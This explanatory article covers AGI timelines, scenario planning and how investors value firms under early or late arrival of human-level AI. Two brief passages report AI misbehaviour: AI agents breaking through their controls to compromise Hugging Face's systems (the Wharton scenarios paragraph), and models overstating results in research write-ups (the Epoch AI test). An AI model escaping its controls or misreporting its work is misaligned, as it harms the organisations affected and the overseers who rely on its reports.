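# Planning for early or late arrival of human-level AI: scenarios, sectors and strategies

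## Human-level AI, timelines and scenario planning

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but investors, lenders and company boards have to commit money for years ahead, and planning methods have developed to deal with this problem. Many of them start from a timeline, which is a person's or a model's estimate of the arrival date, best stated as probabilities spread over many years. Early arrival means within about five years, and late arrival means at least fifteen years away. As of December 2026, some well-informed people expect early arrival, others expect late arrival, and some think human-level AI is already here.

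### What counts as human-level

The usual definition of human-level AI comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify how much work counts as "most" or which tasks to include, so a system could meet the definition if work is measured by hours worked but not if it is measured by wages paid.

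Other definitions set different thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight in use. One requires only the level of a typical human across most professions. A stricter one requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored systems on ten domains of human cognition taken from psychology. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, with long-term memory a conspicuous weakness. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the economy or society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a definition that makes no comparison with people.

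These differences have financial consequences. A system that matches a good accountant may be useless at wiring a house, so AI could meet a definition confined to desk work while building firms carry on much as before. In war games that RAND researchers ran in 2024, players' policy recommendations also varied dramatically with the definition they had in mind and the warning time they thought they had.

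By some definitions, human-level AI has already arrived. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the company said that it likely marks the onset of AGI, according to Franzen's (2026) report from the press briefing, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more evasive when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and pointed out that the term no longer triggers anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

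The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers who see it from the valley can sensibly plan for poor visibility, even though they won't be able to say exactly when they entered it. Ord thinks it is already debatable whether we are inside the cloud. For an investor, a company's announcement that AGI has arrived is therefore a poor basis for a plan. It is better to write down which particular ability would damage or enrich the business, and at what cost.

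### Three dates that people confuse

Even with a fixed definition of human-level AI, its arrival can be dated in three ways. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows; and when it begins to transform society, with effects on productivity, labour markets or security large enough to measure.

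A laboratory might have a system that settles insurance claims as well as an experienced adjuster. Some time later, insurers connect it to their records, satisfy their regulators and let it make payments. Later still, adjusters' wages fall, premiums change and the effects appear in national statistics. Economists call the spread of a technology into everyday use diffusion, and it can be very slow. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

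AI may not take that long. Software spreads over existing networks, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable system might also help firms install it, which electric motors could not do. Sarma and colleagues still use the three stages to sort predictions, but warn against assuming that the gaps between them will be as long as in the past.

Computer scientists mostly forecast the first date and economists the last, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, though an investor who hears only the two years will think one of them must be wrong.

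### How far the definition moves the date

The most cited evidence on timelines is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

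The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is hard to defend. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to deployment, reasoning that full automation of labour requires economic take-up as well as capability. But both survey questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", which counts against this explanation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause but suspect a framing effect. Some respondents may have had adoption in mind despite the instruction. Those asked about occupations had also first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

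The 2047 estimate also depends heavily on how the question was asked. The researchers asked half the sample for the year by which a given probability would be reached, and the other half for the probability by given years. For the question about tasks, the first method gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second gave a 50% chance within 34. The published figure gives the two methods equal weight.

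The survey is also old. Grace and colleagues ran it in the autumn of 2023 and released the results in January 2024, but the journal version came out in October 2025, and citing it by that date can make it seem more recent than it is. In the year before the survey, the estimated date for tasks moved 13 years closer, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The same people would probably give a different answer now.

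More recent forecasts are much earlier, at least those from people who build the systems. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50% in an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. By this he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which for him includes feats like devising new scientific theories, three to six years later.

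Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, means something closer to Legg's full version, a system with the whole range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 Hassabis expected it within two to three years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* profile cited by Kanchwala in *'It's Soon'*. The two founders' forecasts differ by some years, though they seem to be predicting nearly the same thing. Both work for a company that sells AI, which is a reason to treat their forecasts with some caution, but not to ignore them.

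Forecasts from people who don't run AI laboratories vary more. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the average forecast in February 2026 was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The median in 2020 was 50 years away, but both of the 2026 dates had moved two years later over the previous year. Metaculus questions must have conditions that someone can check, and the conditions for AGI are less demanding than many definitions.

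The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has produced some of the 2026 forecasts that place AGI furthest in the future. It regularly surveys AI specialists, economists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the April and May 2026 round. That round defined AGI as commercially available AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

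Those years apply only if more than half of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute first asked how likely that was, and the median answer was 80%. Multiplying the experts' medians together gives, roughly, a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their unconditional even-odds date lies somewhere between. The question also concerns a vote, and the panel may not agree that AGI exists until some time after it does.

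The panel seems to have underestimated near-term progress. Its experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. The evaluation group METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Its 2050 forecast could still be right, since the last tenth of office work may take decades even if software benchmarks improve faster than the panel expected.

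### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about the future with a date and a probability, such as the 50% chance by 2033 on Metaculus, and people can eventually score its accuracy. A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future. Planners write scenarios to find out how a plan would fare in that future, and a scenario need not have a probability.

People often mistake scenarios for predictions. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a laboratory that lets its systems improve themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, once had a median date of 2027, but his median had moved later by the time of writing, and 2027 served as an illustrative early case. Much of the press still reported it as a prediction. Forethought describes Kokotajlo's later forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is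 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord remarks that a smart policymaker who heard all this would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and that this would be a better summary than "four years".

Scenario planning is much older than the debate about AI. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, described ways a nuclear war might unfold so that planners could think them through. Pierre Wack, a French planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, did the most to bring the method into business. Oil companies were used to planning for steady growth in demand and a stable price. In 1972, Wack and his colleagues in London presented Shell's top managers with several scenarios for the oil market. In one, the exporting countries held back supply and the price jumped. These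 countries had a motive to do so, since some were already earning more than they could usefully spend.

War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers cut their exports, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Shell's managers had already thought about a world of scarce oil, although Wack had not predicted the war. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, Wack argued that the real purpose of a scenario was to change how managers saw their world. How much money this made for Shell is harder to establish, because the story comes largely from people who worked there.

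In their review, Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for an early AGI date the way defence planners prepare for an attack they consider unlikely, without first settling its exact probability. They also recommend deciding in advance what would trigger a revision of the plan.

### Why the date matters to someone committing money

Many investments last for years or decades. Large technology companies write off their servers over roughly five or six years, an office lease may run for ten, and a gas-fired power station can operate for thirty or more. Shares have no end date, and much of a growing company's share price depends on earnings more than a decade away.

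Suppose a firm signs a ten-year lease on a call centre at the start of 2027. Forethought breaks Kokotajlo's distribution down by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after, which ends in January 2037, about when the lease does. On those numbers, there is a 76% chance that expert-level AI arrives before the lease ends. The LEAP experts' answers imply less than 20%. The two sources disagree about what will happen, and their definitions cannot explain the gap, because Kokotajlo's definition requires more skill than LEAP's, even allowing for the panel's vote and its limit on cost.

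The tenant has a further problem because a call centre could empty long before anyone builds human-level AI, if a narrower system can answer the phones, or stay full for years afterwards, if the firm's customers or regulators insist on people. The date of deployment is therefore the one that matters for the lease. A holder of long-dated government bonds has more reason to watch the date when the whole economy changes. Share prices can move before all three dates, as soon as enough traders expect them.

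Planners have responded to this in three ways. Some plan for early arrival, because they think the evidence points that way or because being caught unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. Others plan for late arrival, or for slow adoption regardless of what laboratories achieve, and expect most existing businesses to keep making money for a long time. A third group doesn't pick a date and looks for plans that would work tolerably well across the whole range. This is close to Ord's advice. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from three years to a hundred.

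## How a scenario set is built and turned into a valuation

Building a scenario set and turning it into a valuation takes six steps. Planners first choose the decision and its time horizon, then pick the uncertainties that matter most to it, and then write a few internally consistent futures. Next, they translate each future into prices, demand, wages and interest rates, and value the firm or portfolio in each one. Finally, they choose signposts, observable measures that will show which future is unfolding. Most published scenario sets cover little beyond the first three steps, so an investor who wants a valuation has to do the rest.

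### From a decision to a handful of futures

The decision comes first because it determines what the scenarios need to cover. The tenant of the call centre needs scenarios about software that answers phones, while a fund that buys a gas-fired power station needs scenarios about electricity prices over several decades.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for civil servants who want to test policies, explains how its staff took the next two steps. For a first edition in 2023, they consulted more than 70 experts and chose capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics as the five uncertainties. Each had two extreme outcomes, giving 32 possible combinations. The staff checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026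 edition keeps the method and adds labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty, because the first edition had mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs.

Voting for diversity makes sense if the aim is to test a policy against very different conditions. But the five scenarios chosen this way are not necessarily the five most likely, and nothing in the procedure makes them equally likely.

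### Which published sets vary the speed of AI

*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), is the early model for scenarios based on an arrival date. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, described three futures and gave each a probability of more than 10%. In "business as usual", AI automates some office work and displaced workers move to jobs that are, on average, more productive. In the other two, AGI arrives in 20 years or in five, a range taken from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Korinek's October 2024 slides, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (JVI, 2024), shortened the fast case to three to five years and kept the same minimum probability.

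The British set also varies the speed of AI progress. In two of its five scenarios, progress has slowed by 2030 and AI beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In another two, progress has continued and AI matches most people at most of these tasks. In the fifth, progress has taken off and AI beats experts at virtually all of them. The two slow scenarios are the most useful to an investor because they show how much can differ at the same level of capability. In "Slow Burn", AI displaces few workers outside fields such as software engineering, customer service and accountancy. In "Open Frontier", it displaces considerably more, because cheap models that anyone can download are good enough for most uses. AI developers' valuations fall in 2028 in both scenarios.

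The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) builds four scenarios by combining the speed of AI progress (exponential or incremental) with the readiness of the workforce (widespread or limited). If progress is exponential and readiness is widespread, world economic growth approaches double digits. If progress is exponential but readiness is limited, a handful of technology companies drive profit margins up while unemployment spikes and consumer confidence falls. The forum shows how eight indicators, including the operating margins of large American companies, would move in each scenario, but it uses only arrows, which it calls illustrative.

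Some similar-looking sets vary something other than AI capability. *4 scenarios for the future of AI*, which Franz wrote for the investment manager Capital Group, crosses the level of AI adoption with the stance of government policy and financial conditions. Because capability isn't an axis, an investor could use the set to think about overbuilt data centres, but not about whether human-level AI arrives in 2029 or 2045. The IMF's later exercise, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, deliberately assumes rapid technical progress in both of its five-year paths, which differ in whether adoption is uneven or runaway.

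*Unlocking Possibilities*, by the consultancy EY, describes four futures for business by 2030 that mix differences in AI capability, regulation and control. In "Growth", AI agents take on whole workflows, and in "Transform", AGI runs enterprises without people. In "Constraint", regulation holds AI back. In "Collapse", one dominant entity controls AI, though the name could suggest that the technology fails. The Information's *Four AI futures for enterprise tech* (2025) reports a survey of 261 of the publication's readers, in which 72% thought Growth was likely within 12 months, 40% Transform, 15% Constraint and 22% Collapse. Readers could call more than one future likely, so the shares add up to 149% and can't be used as probabilities in a valuation. The 40% for Transform also doesn't measure belief in AGI within a year, because the survey described that future as advanced systems that can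 automate entire business functions, without mentioning AGI.

New scenario sets are still being published. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), which the Wharton School published for business leaders in late November, starts from six months of conflicting signals, including an incident in which AI agents broke through their controls and compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

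| Set | What varies | Does the speed of capability vary? | Sectors or jobs named | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek, 2023 | Date of AGI | Yes | Cognitive work in general | Above 10% each |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties | Yes, three paths | Software, customer service, accountancy, finance, health and others | None |
| World Economic Forum | AI progress, workforce readiness | Yes, two speeds | Care, hospitality, skilled trades | None |
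| Franz (Capital Group) | Adoption, policy and finance | No | Data centres, power, semiconductors | None |
| Barhoumi and colleagues (IMF) | Adoption | No, rapid in both | Services and industry | None |
| EY | Workflows, AGI, regulation, concentration | Partly | Business in general | Overlapping survey shares |

Even the sets that vary the speed of AI progress mostly stop at 2030. A scenario in which progress has slowed by then is consistent with human-level AI arriving in 2033 or in 2060. The British set adds a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario, but Korinek's 20-year case is still the most useful of these for a long-lived asset, because it follows the economy until a late arrival.

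### How the Korinek–Suh model works

The figures behind Korinek's article come from a model he built with the economist Donghyun Suh. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break all human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, preferably measured by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet ranks near the bottom, while walking over uneven ground ranks much higher, even though people find it easy.

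An "automation index" rises through this ranking exponentially, much as computing power has. Machines or people can do any task below the index, but only people can do those above it. If human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, some work always remains for people. If the brain's abilities are finite, the index eventually passes the hardest task and machines can do them all. Korinek and Suh define AGI as the ability to do all human tasks, which is stricter than the ability to do most valuable work.

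Wages depend on whether workers are scarce compared with machines. Call the share of automated tasks Φ, the stock of capital K and the supply of labour L. Firms spread their capital over the automated tasks, so each gets K/Φ, and their workers over the rest, so each gets L/(1 − Φ). The tasks complement each other, which means that plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. As long as capital is more plentiful in the automated tasks than labour is in the remaining ones, workers earn more than machines do. Automation spreads the capital more thinly and crowds the workers into fewer tasks. The tipping point comes when

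K/L = Φ/(1 − Φ).

Past this point, some workers have to do tasks that machines could do equally well, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with about 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. With that much capital, the tipping point is 4.6/5.6, or about 82% of tasks. If people invest in more machines, the tipping point moves up, so the path of wages depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment.

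The simulations give four paths:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise roughly in step.
- **AGI in 20 years.** Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. Output growth settles at 18% a year.
- **AGI in five years.** The collapse in wages comes after about three years, and the surge in output starts sooner.
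- **A bout of automation.** Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, investment catches up, and from around year nine wages rise again.

The paper's parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.4 units of output and a floor of 0.5, so the wage "collapse" is a fall of nearly two-thirds. It happens when machines can do most tasks but not all, so a firm that waited for AGI in Korinek and Suh's strict sense before changing its plans would act too late.

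Faster automation can help workers in this model, up to a point. When the supply of hard tasks is endless, the paper's formulas and parameters imply that long-run wages grow fastest if machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year, nine times the business-as-usual rate. Wages collapse permanently only above 18% a year, when investment can no longer keep up with automation.

The results depend on what else is scarce. Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of income. Wages then peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and reach the floor after 25. The owners of the scarce input would do well, but an investor can learn little else about sectors from the model. It has a single final product and perfect competition, so no firm has a brand, a patent or loyal customers. It also omits the regulatory and organisational delays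 that, according to Korinek's IMF article, might make AGI spread more slowly than the technology allows.

### Turning a scenario into prices, wages and interest rates

A newer model, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to what someone valuing a firm needs. The working paper is from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. It separates workers in "cognitive" occupations, such as managers, professionals, sales staff and office staff, from everyone else, and describes three scenarios to 2030. In each, the share of tasks AI affects is the share it can do multiplied by the share of that work for which people use it. In the extreme scenario, AI can do 50% of tasks and people use it for 60% of that work, so it affects 30% of tasks.

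| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Net return on capital per year | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

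The effects differ between firms. In the extreme scenario, a building contractor pays a third more for labour than it would have without AI, though it may be able to pass the cost on in a booming economy. An accountancy firm pays less for staff, but its clients may need fewer accountants. Total labour income barely changes, but cognitive workers' total income falls by 31%, so a restaurant in an office district could lose trade even though GDP is a third higher.

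Relative prices need the same treatment. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Korinek suggests that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. A planner has to work out which of these the firm buys and which it sells.

This step adds its own uncertainty. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with the same AI abilities and use but different assumptions about how readily investors supply capital. When supply responds weakly, the average wage ends up 9.2% below its path without AI and the return on capital reaches 10.3%. When investors supply as much as firms want at the usual return, the average wage ends up 30.1% above that path and the return stays at 6.5%. The model also leaves out business cycles, financial crises and the possibility that lower spending by unemployed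 people leads other people to lose their jobs, all of which matter to shareholders.

### Valuing one firm

Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year, its earnings grow by 3% a year, and investors discount future earnings at 9%, the return they require for holding the shares. The displacement hazard is the chance per year that AI ends the firm's earnings, given that they have lasted so far. If all these rates stay constant,

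value = earnings / (discount rate − growth + displacement hazard).

The hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, because later earnings are less likely to arrive. With no hazard, the value is 100/(0.09 − 0.03), or $1,667 million. About 55% of this comes from earnings beyond year ten, which valuers usually combine into a single figure called terminal value. They often forecast the first few years line by line and then assume steady growth for ever, so more than half of the price can depend on an assumption that AI might overturn.

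A hazard of 2% lowers the value to 100/0.08, or $1,250 million, and a hazard of 20% lowers it to 100/0.26, or $385 million. The firm has roughly an 82% chance of lasting ten years in the first case and a 14% chance in the second. An investor who thinks the two cases equally likely would value the firm at about $817 million.

The correct method is to value the firm in each scenario and then average the values. Averaging the hazards first gives a hazard of 11% and a value of only $588 million, which is too low because the averaged hazard understates the chance that the firm survives and is worth a lot.

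With a constant hazard, the firm's value does not depend on when human-level AI arrives, but it does if the hazard begins only on arrival. Suppose the firm faces no hazard until AI arrives and 20% a year from then on. The firm is worth about $717 million today if AI arrives in five years and about $1,145 million, or 60% more, if it arrives in 15 years. Even with the 15-year arrival, the firm is worth almost a third less than it would be with no hazard.

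The basic formula also assumes that the firm's earnings stop all at once. Most businesses decline gradually, losing customers or cutting prices for years. A steady decline is easy to include, since earnings that grow by 3% a year with an 8% hazard have the same expected value, about $714 million, as earnings that are certain to shrink by 5% a year. Lenders would still care about the difference, because the shrinking firm can repay some of its debt as it declines. If the decline speeds up or levels off, the valuer needs a forecast for each year.

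Adaptation can matter even more. The formula values a displaced firm at zero, but a real one might use AI to cut its costs, move into another market or sell its buildings. If the firm with the 20% hazard could keep 30% of its earnings after displacement, its value would double to $769 million. Some firms would earn more because of AI, which a hazard cannot represent.

Discount rates may also change with the scenario. In the extreme scenario of 2026, the return on capital rises by 1.8 percentage points, and adding this to the 9% discount rate raises it to 10.8%. At that rate, the firm with the 20% hazard loses about 6% of its value, while a firm that AI could never displace loses 23% because much more of its value lies in the distant future. An investor who buys safe, long-lived assets to protect against early arrival could therefore lose money on them if it comes, unless the assets' earnings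 also grow faster.

The size of the change in rates is hard to predict. In 2026 slides for the Bank of England, Korinek equates the neutral real interest rate under AGI (the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy) with the productivity of machines minus depreciation. With the 2024 paper's parameters, that comes to 40% a year. The extreme scenario of 2026 has only 8.3%, but its model doesn't tie the return on capital to economic growth, and Korinek and colleagues warn that doing so could raise the return substantially. Rapid growth can also break the valuation formula. If a firm's earnings grew with the economy at 15% a year, growth would exceed the 9% discount rate and the formula would give a negative value. Such growth has to go into a year-by-year forecast that ends at some point.

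### Choosing signposts

The last step is to decide what evidence would change the valuation. Korinek's IMF article suggests technical benchmarks, investment in AI, adoption across the economy, and statistics on productivity and jobs. These tend to move in roughly that order, so the earliest signs are also the least directly tied to a firm's earnings.

Korinek and colleagues point to the inputs of their own model as signposts, such as the share of tasks AI can do, the share of firms that use it and the time a displaced worker takes to find a job. GDP is a poor signpost for a decision due next year, because almost all of the difference in GDP between their three scenarios appears after 2027. The call-centre tenant would do better to watch the share of calls that software settles without a person, and to write down now what share would justify stopping lease renewals.

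### Missing probabilities and awkward cases

Critics of scenario planning object that a diagram with four boxes hides the probabilities. Readers may treat scenarios in boxes of the same size as equally likely, though nobody has argued that they are. The Government Office for Science leaves likelihoods out on purpose, reasoning that more data and calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That is reasonable for testing whether a plan would survive, since a company can check whether it could repay its debts in every scenario without knowing which one is likely. But setting a price requires weighting the scenarios by probability.

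Korinek's minimum probability of 10% for each future helps but is still too loose for a valuation. Suppose the firm above faces the 20% hazard if AGI comes in five years and the 2% hazard in the other two futures. The five-year future could have any probability from just over 10% to just under 80%, so the firm could be worth anything from about $1,160 million down to about $560 million.

The boxes also leave out some combinations. The British scenarios mostly assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though the report that presents them acknowledges that laws, habits or costs could keep adoption low even when capability is high. This is one of the most important cases for an investor, because the firm would be worth $1,145 million instead of $717 million if human-level AI arrived in five years but the hazard to the firm didn't begin for another ten. Korinek and Suh's bout of automation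 is another awkward case, since an investor who sold at the bottom of the collapse in wages and demand would miss the recovery. Even a published box may not fit its own axes. Franz places "Balanced path" under tight policy, then describes policy as supportive in some countries and cautious in others.

Planners can add the missing cases and value them like any others. Where probabilities are missing, they can start from a price and calculate the probability that would justify it. If the seller of the firm asks for $1,000 million, a buyer breaks even if the 2% hazard has a 71% chance of being the right one. The buyer then only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 71%, which is easier than estimating it exactly. Two well-informed buyers could still disagree, because forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive differ widely.

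## The case for planning on early arrival

People who plan on early arrival point to the recent record. Todd scored past forecasts and found that AI had mostly improved faster than forecasters expected. After several years of this, a planner has some reason to give less weight to a median date of 2047 or 2050.

They also argue that preparing too late can do more harm than preparing too early. If a firm prepares for human-level AI by 2030 and it arrives in 2045, the firm has paid for flexibility it didn't need, such as shorter leases. A firm that plans for 2045 may have debts it cannot repay if AI arrives in 2030. This argument only works when preparation is cheap. Someone who sells a sound business at a low price, or borrows to buy AI shares, can lose a great deal if AI arrives later than expected.

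Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, holds an extreme version of the view. According to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, he predicted in a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026 that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive in 2028. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he had expected human-level AI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2030.

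### AI that does AI research

The main argument for an early date is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Models write training code, run experiments and find ways to get more out of the same chips. This work produces better models, which can take over more of the research.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. At OpenAI, AI agents put in about eight working days for every human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), an account of Aschenbrenner's letter. In 2022, models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds. In early 2026, they did so on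 tasks that take about 12 hours, according to METR measurements cited by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 455*.

The share of research that AI can do matters because the remaining work limits the overall speed. If AI did a share s of the research instantly and did not help with the rest, research would run 1/(1 − s) times as fast. That is 1.35 times as fast at 26%, twice as fast at 50%, and 20 times as fast at 95%. Aschenbrenner expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, so in this simple calculation most of the acceleration comes in those five months. According to *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he concedes that he assumed the curve behind these dates rather than fitting it to data.

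Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 also requires a large jump from the present pace. He estimates that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) has grown about tenfold a year, with hardware and algorithms each contributing roughly a factor of three. If hardware improves at *h* times its usual pace and algorithms at *a* times theirs, overall progress runs at (*h* + *a*)/2 times the normal rate. He thinks algorithms now improve two to three times as fast as before, which gives 1.5 to 2 times the normal rate overall if hardware keeps its usual pace. But his median forecast for 2027 is about three normal years of progress in one. With the same hardware pace, algorithms would have to improve at five times their usual pace.

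The evidence for today's figure is reasonably good. 晓静 reports that METR, working from Anthropic's internal data, estimated that by October the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. Anthropic was more cautious in its August risk report. It said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

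The evidence that AI can supply the ideas is much weaker. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

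*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another test, in which agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers and the papers' own authors graded the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and there are signs that AI research judgement is improving. Claude matched a human researcher's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

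Faster engineering alone could bring human-level AI forward by some years. Reaching superintelligence in 2028 also requires AI to take over deciding which ideas to try, which it has so far done badly when outsiders checked.

### What stays scarce when thinking is cheap

An investor who expects human-level AI to arrive early still has to decide what to own, and it helps to consider what will stay scarce when skilled thinking becomes cheap. Cheap thinking raises demand for whatever it needs to be useful, and if suppliers respond slowly, prices rise and the owners gain. But cheap thinking may also help suppliers produce more, in which case the gain lasts only a few years.

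**Chips** are the most direct case, because AI cannot run without them. Aschenbrenner reckons that one H100, an Nvidia chip, has about the computing power of a human brain, and he expects its rent to reach hundreds of dollars an hour as it comes to reflect the value of the chip's work. Short-term rents rose from between $1 and $2 an hour to more than $5, according to his letter. But by 25 November the data company Ornn put the rent at $3.10, and traders on the prediction market Polymarket expected $2.16 in December 2028, 凤凰网 reports. Customers will pay the full value of a chip's work only if they cannot rent another chip for less. That would require a lasting shortage, which is doubtful, especially if AI helps to design chips and build factories.

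Electricity is more likely to stay scarce, because new lines and grid connections need permits and construction crews as well as engineers. But suppliers have already responded on a large scale. The American pipeline of new gas-fired capacity exceeded 250 gigawatts, as Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Many of those projects may never open, but an investor who pays a high price for an existing plant is assuming that most won't. Regulators can also cap what a power company earns.

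**Land** carries risk even though it cannot be manufactured. Much of the value of city land comes from well-paid people who want to live near their offices, and early arrival could reduce both their pay and the need for offices. Office districts might therefore lose value, though a site beside a substation might gain. Aschenbrenner expects property to crash.

**Minerals** such as copper should gain if AI leads to a building boom, because a new mine can take well over a decade to open. In Korinek and Suh's model, an input in fixed supply holds wages down and benefits its owner. Fixed supply is the weakest assumption here, since better exploration and substitutes could ease the constraint. In an extreme case, Aschenbrenner thinks gold would lose its value if robots mined asteroids in the early 2030s, and he recommends the *Mona Lisa* as something AI can't make obsolete.

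**Robots** would let cheap AI do physical work, so demand for them could be enormous. They wouldn't stay scarce for long, because once several manufacturers can build good robots, they will compete on price. Most of the benefit may then go to the construction companies, farms and warehouses that buy them. The hardware could also take longer to become reliable than the software that controls it.

**Licensed or trusted access** includes bank charters, hospital licences, and a firm's right to handle confidential records. AI can produce a diagnosis without being allowed to treat the patient. An owner of such access gains if the law stays as it is, but that is uncertain because a legislature can issue more licences or change who needs one. Trust is harder to create by law, although customers may come to trust an AI system that makes fewer mistakes.

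### Who loses

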